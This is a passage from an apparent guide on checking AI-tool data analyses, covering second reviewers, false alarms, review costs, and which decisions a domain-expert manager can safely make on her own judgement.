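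Much of the gain comes from having a second person check the analysis. If their misses were independent, two domain experts would catch 60% of errors and two technical reviewers would catch 63%, not far below the 66% for the mixed pair. But people with the same background are likely to miss the same things. If their misses overlapped completely, the second person would add nothing and the pair would catch 40%.

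A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct analyses, again independently, the pair objects to 19%. If 20 of every 100 analyses are wrong, the pair would flag about 13 wrong ones and 15 correct ones, and someone would have to work out which were which.

Few companies could afford to have a technical person review every analysis. Suppose 5% of results are wrong and adding a technical reviewer raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%. One review in 100 would catch an error that the manager would have missed (0.05 × 0.20). If a review costs 300, it pays for itself only when a wrong answer would cost more than 30,000. A second AI can do some of this work for less. Anthropic found that having Claude challenge its own draft answers raised accuracy by 6% but made answers take 72% longer.

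### What a domain expert can accept alone

Whether the manager needs help depends partly on how large an error it would take to change her decision. With the prior used earlier, she has an even chance of noticing a figure that is 22% too high, and a 95% chance of noticing one that is about 44% too high. She can therefore rely on her own judgement if only a large error would change her decision, but should get another check if a small one would.

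| Decision | Smallest error that matters | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to discuss a region's sales at a team meeting | Large, and easy to put right later | Her own range, written first |
| Whether to keep a shop that sells three times what it needs to | The figure would have to be three times too high | Her own range and a look at the definition |
| Whether staff earn a bonus for revenue above 10.3 million | 3% | Finance's total, or a technical reviewer if there isn't one |
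| Whether to double the advertising budget | Any error about cause and effect | Someone with statistical skill |

The shop decision has high stakes, but she could still make it alone if she knows that shop's sales well, because she would probably notice an error big enough to change the answer. The bonus decision may involve less money, but refunds worth 5% of sales would reverse it. In the advertising case, the conclusion could be wrong even if the sales figures are accurate.

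All of this assumes that the manager knows the data. If the retailer buys a competitor, she will be new to the competitor's figures, however long she has worked in retail. She may not know whether its revenue includes sales tax or how it records returns, and her sense of a normal quarter no longer applies. She can still use the AI tool to explore the data and decide what to ask. Before she acts on an answer or passes it on, she should ask someone who worked with those figures what the terms mean and which total to trust.
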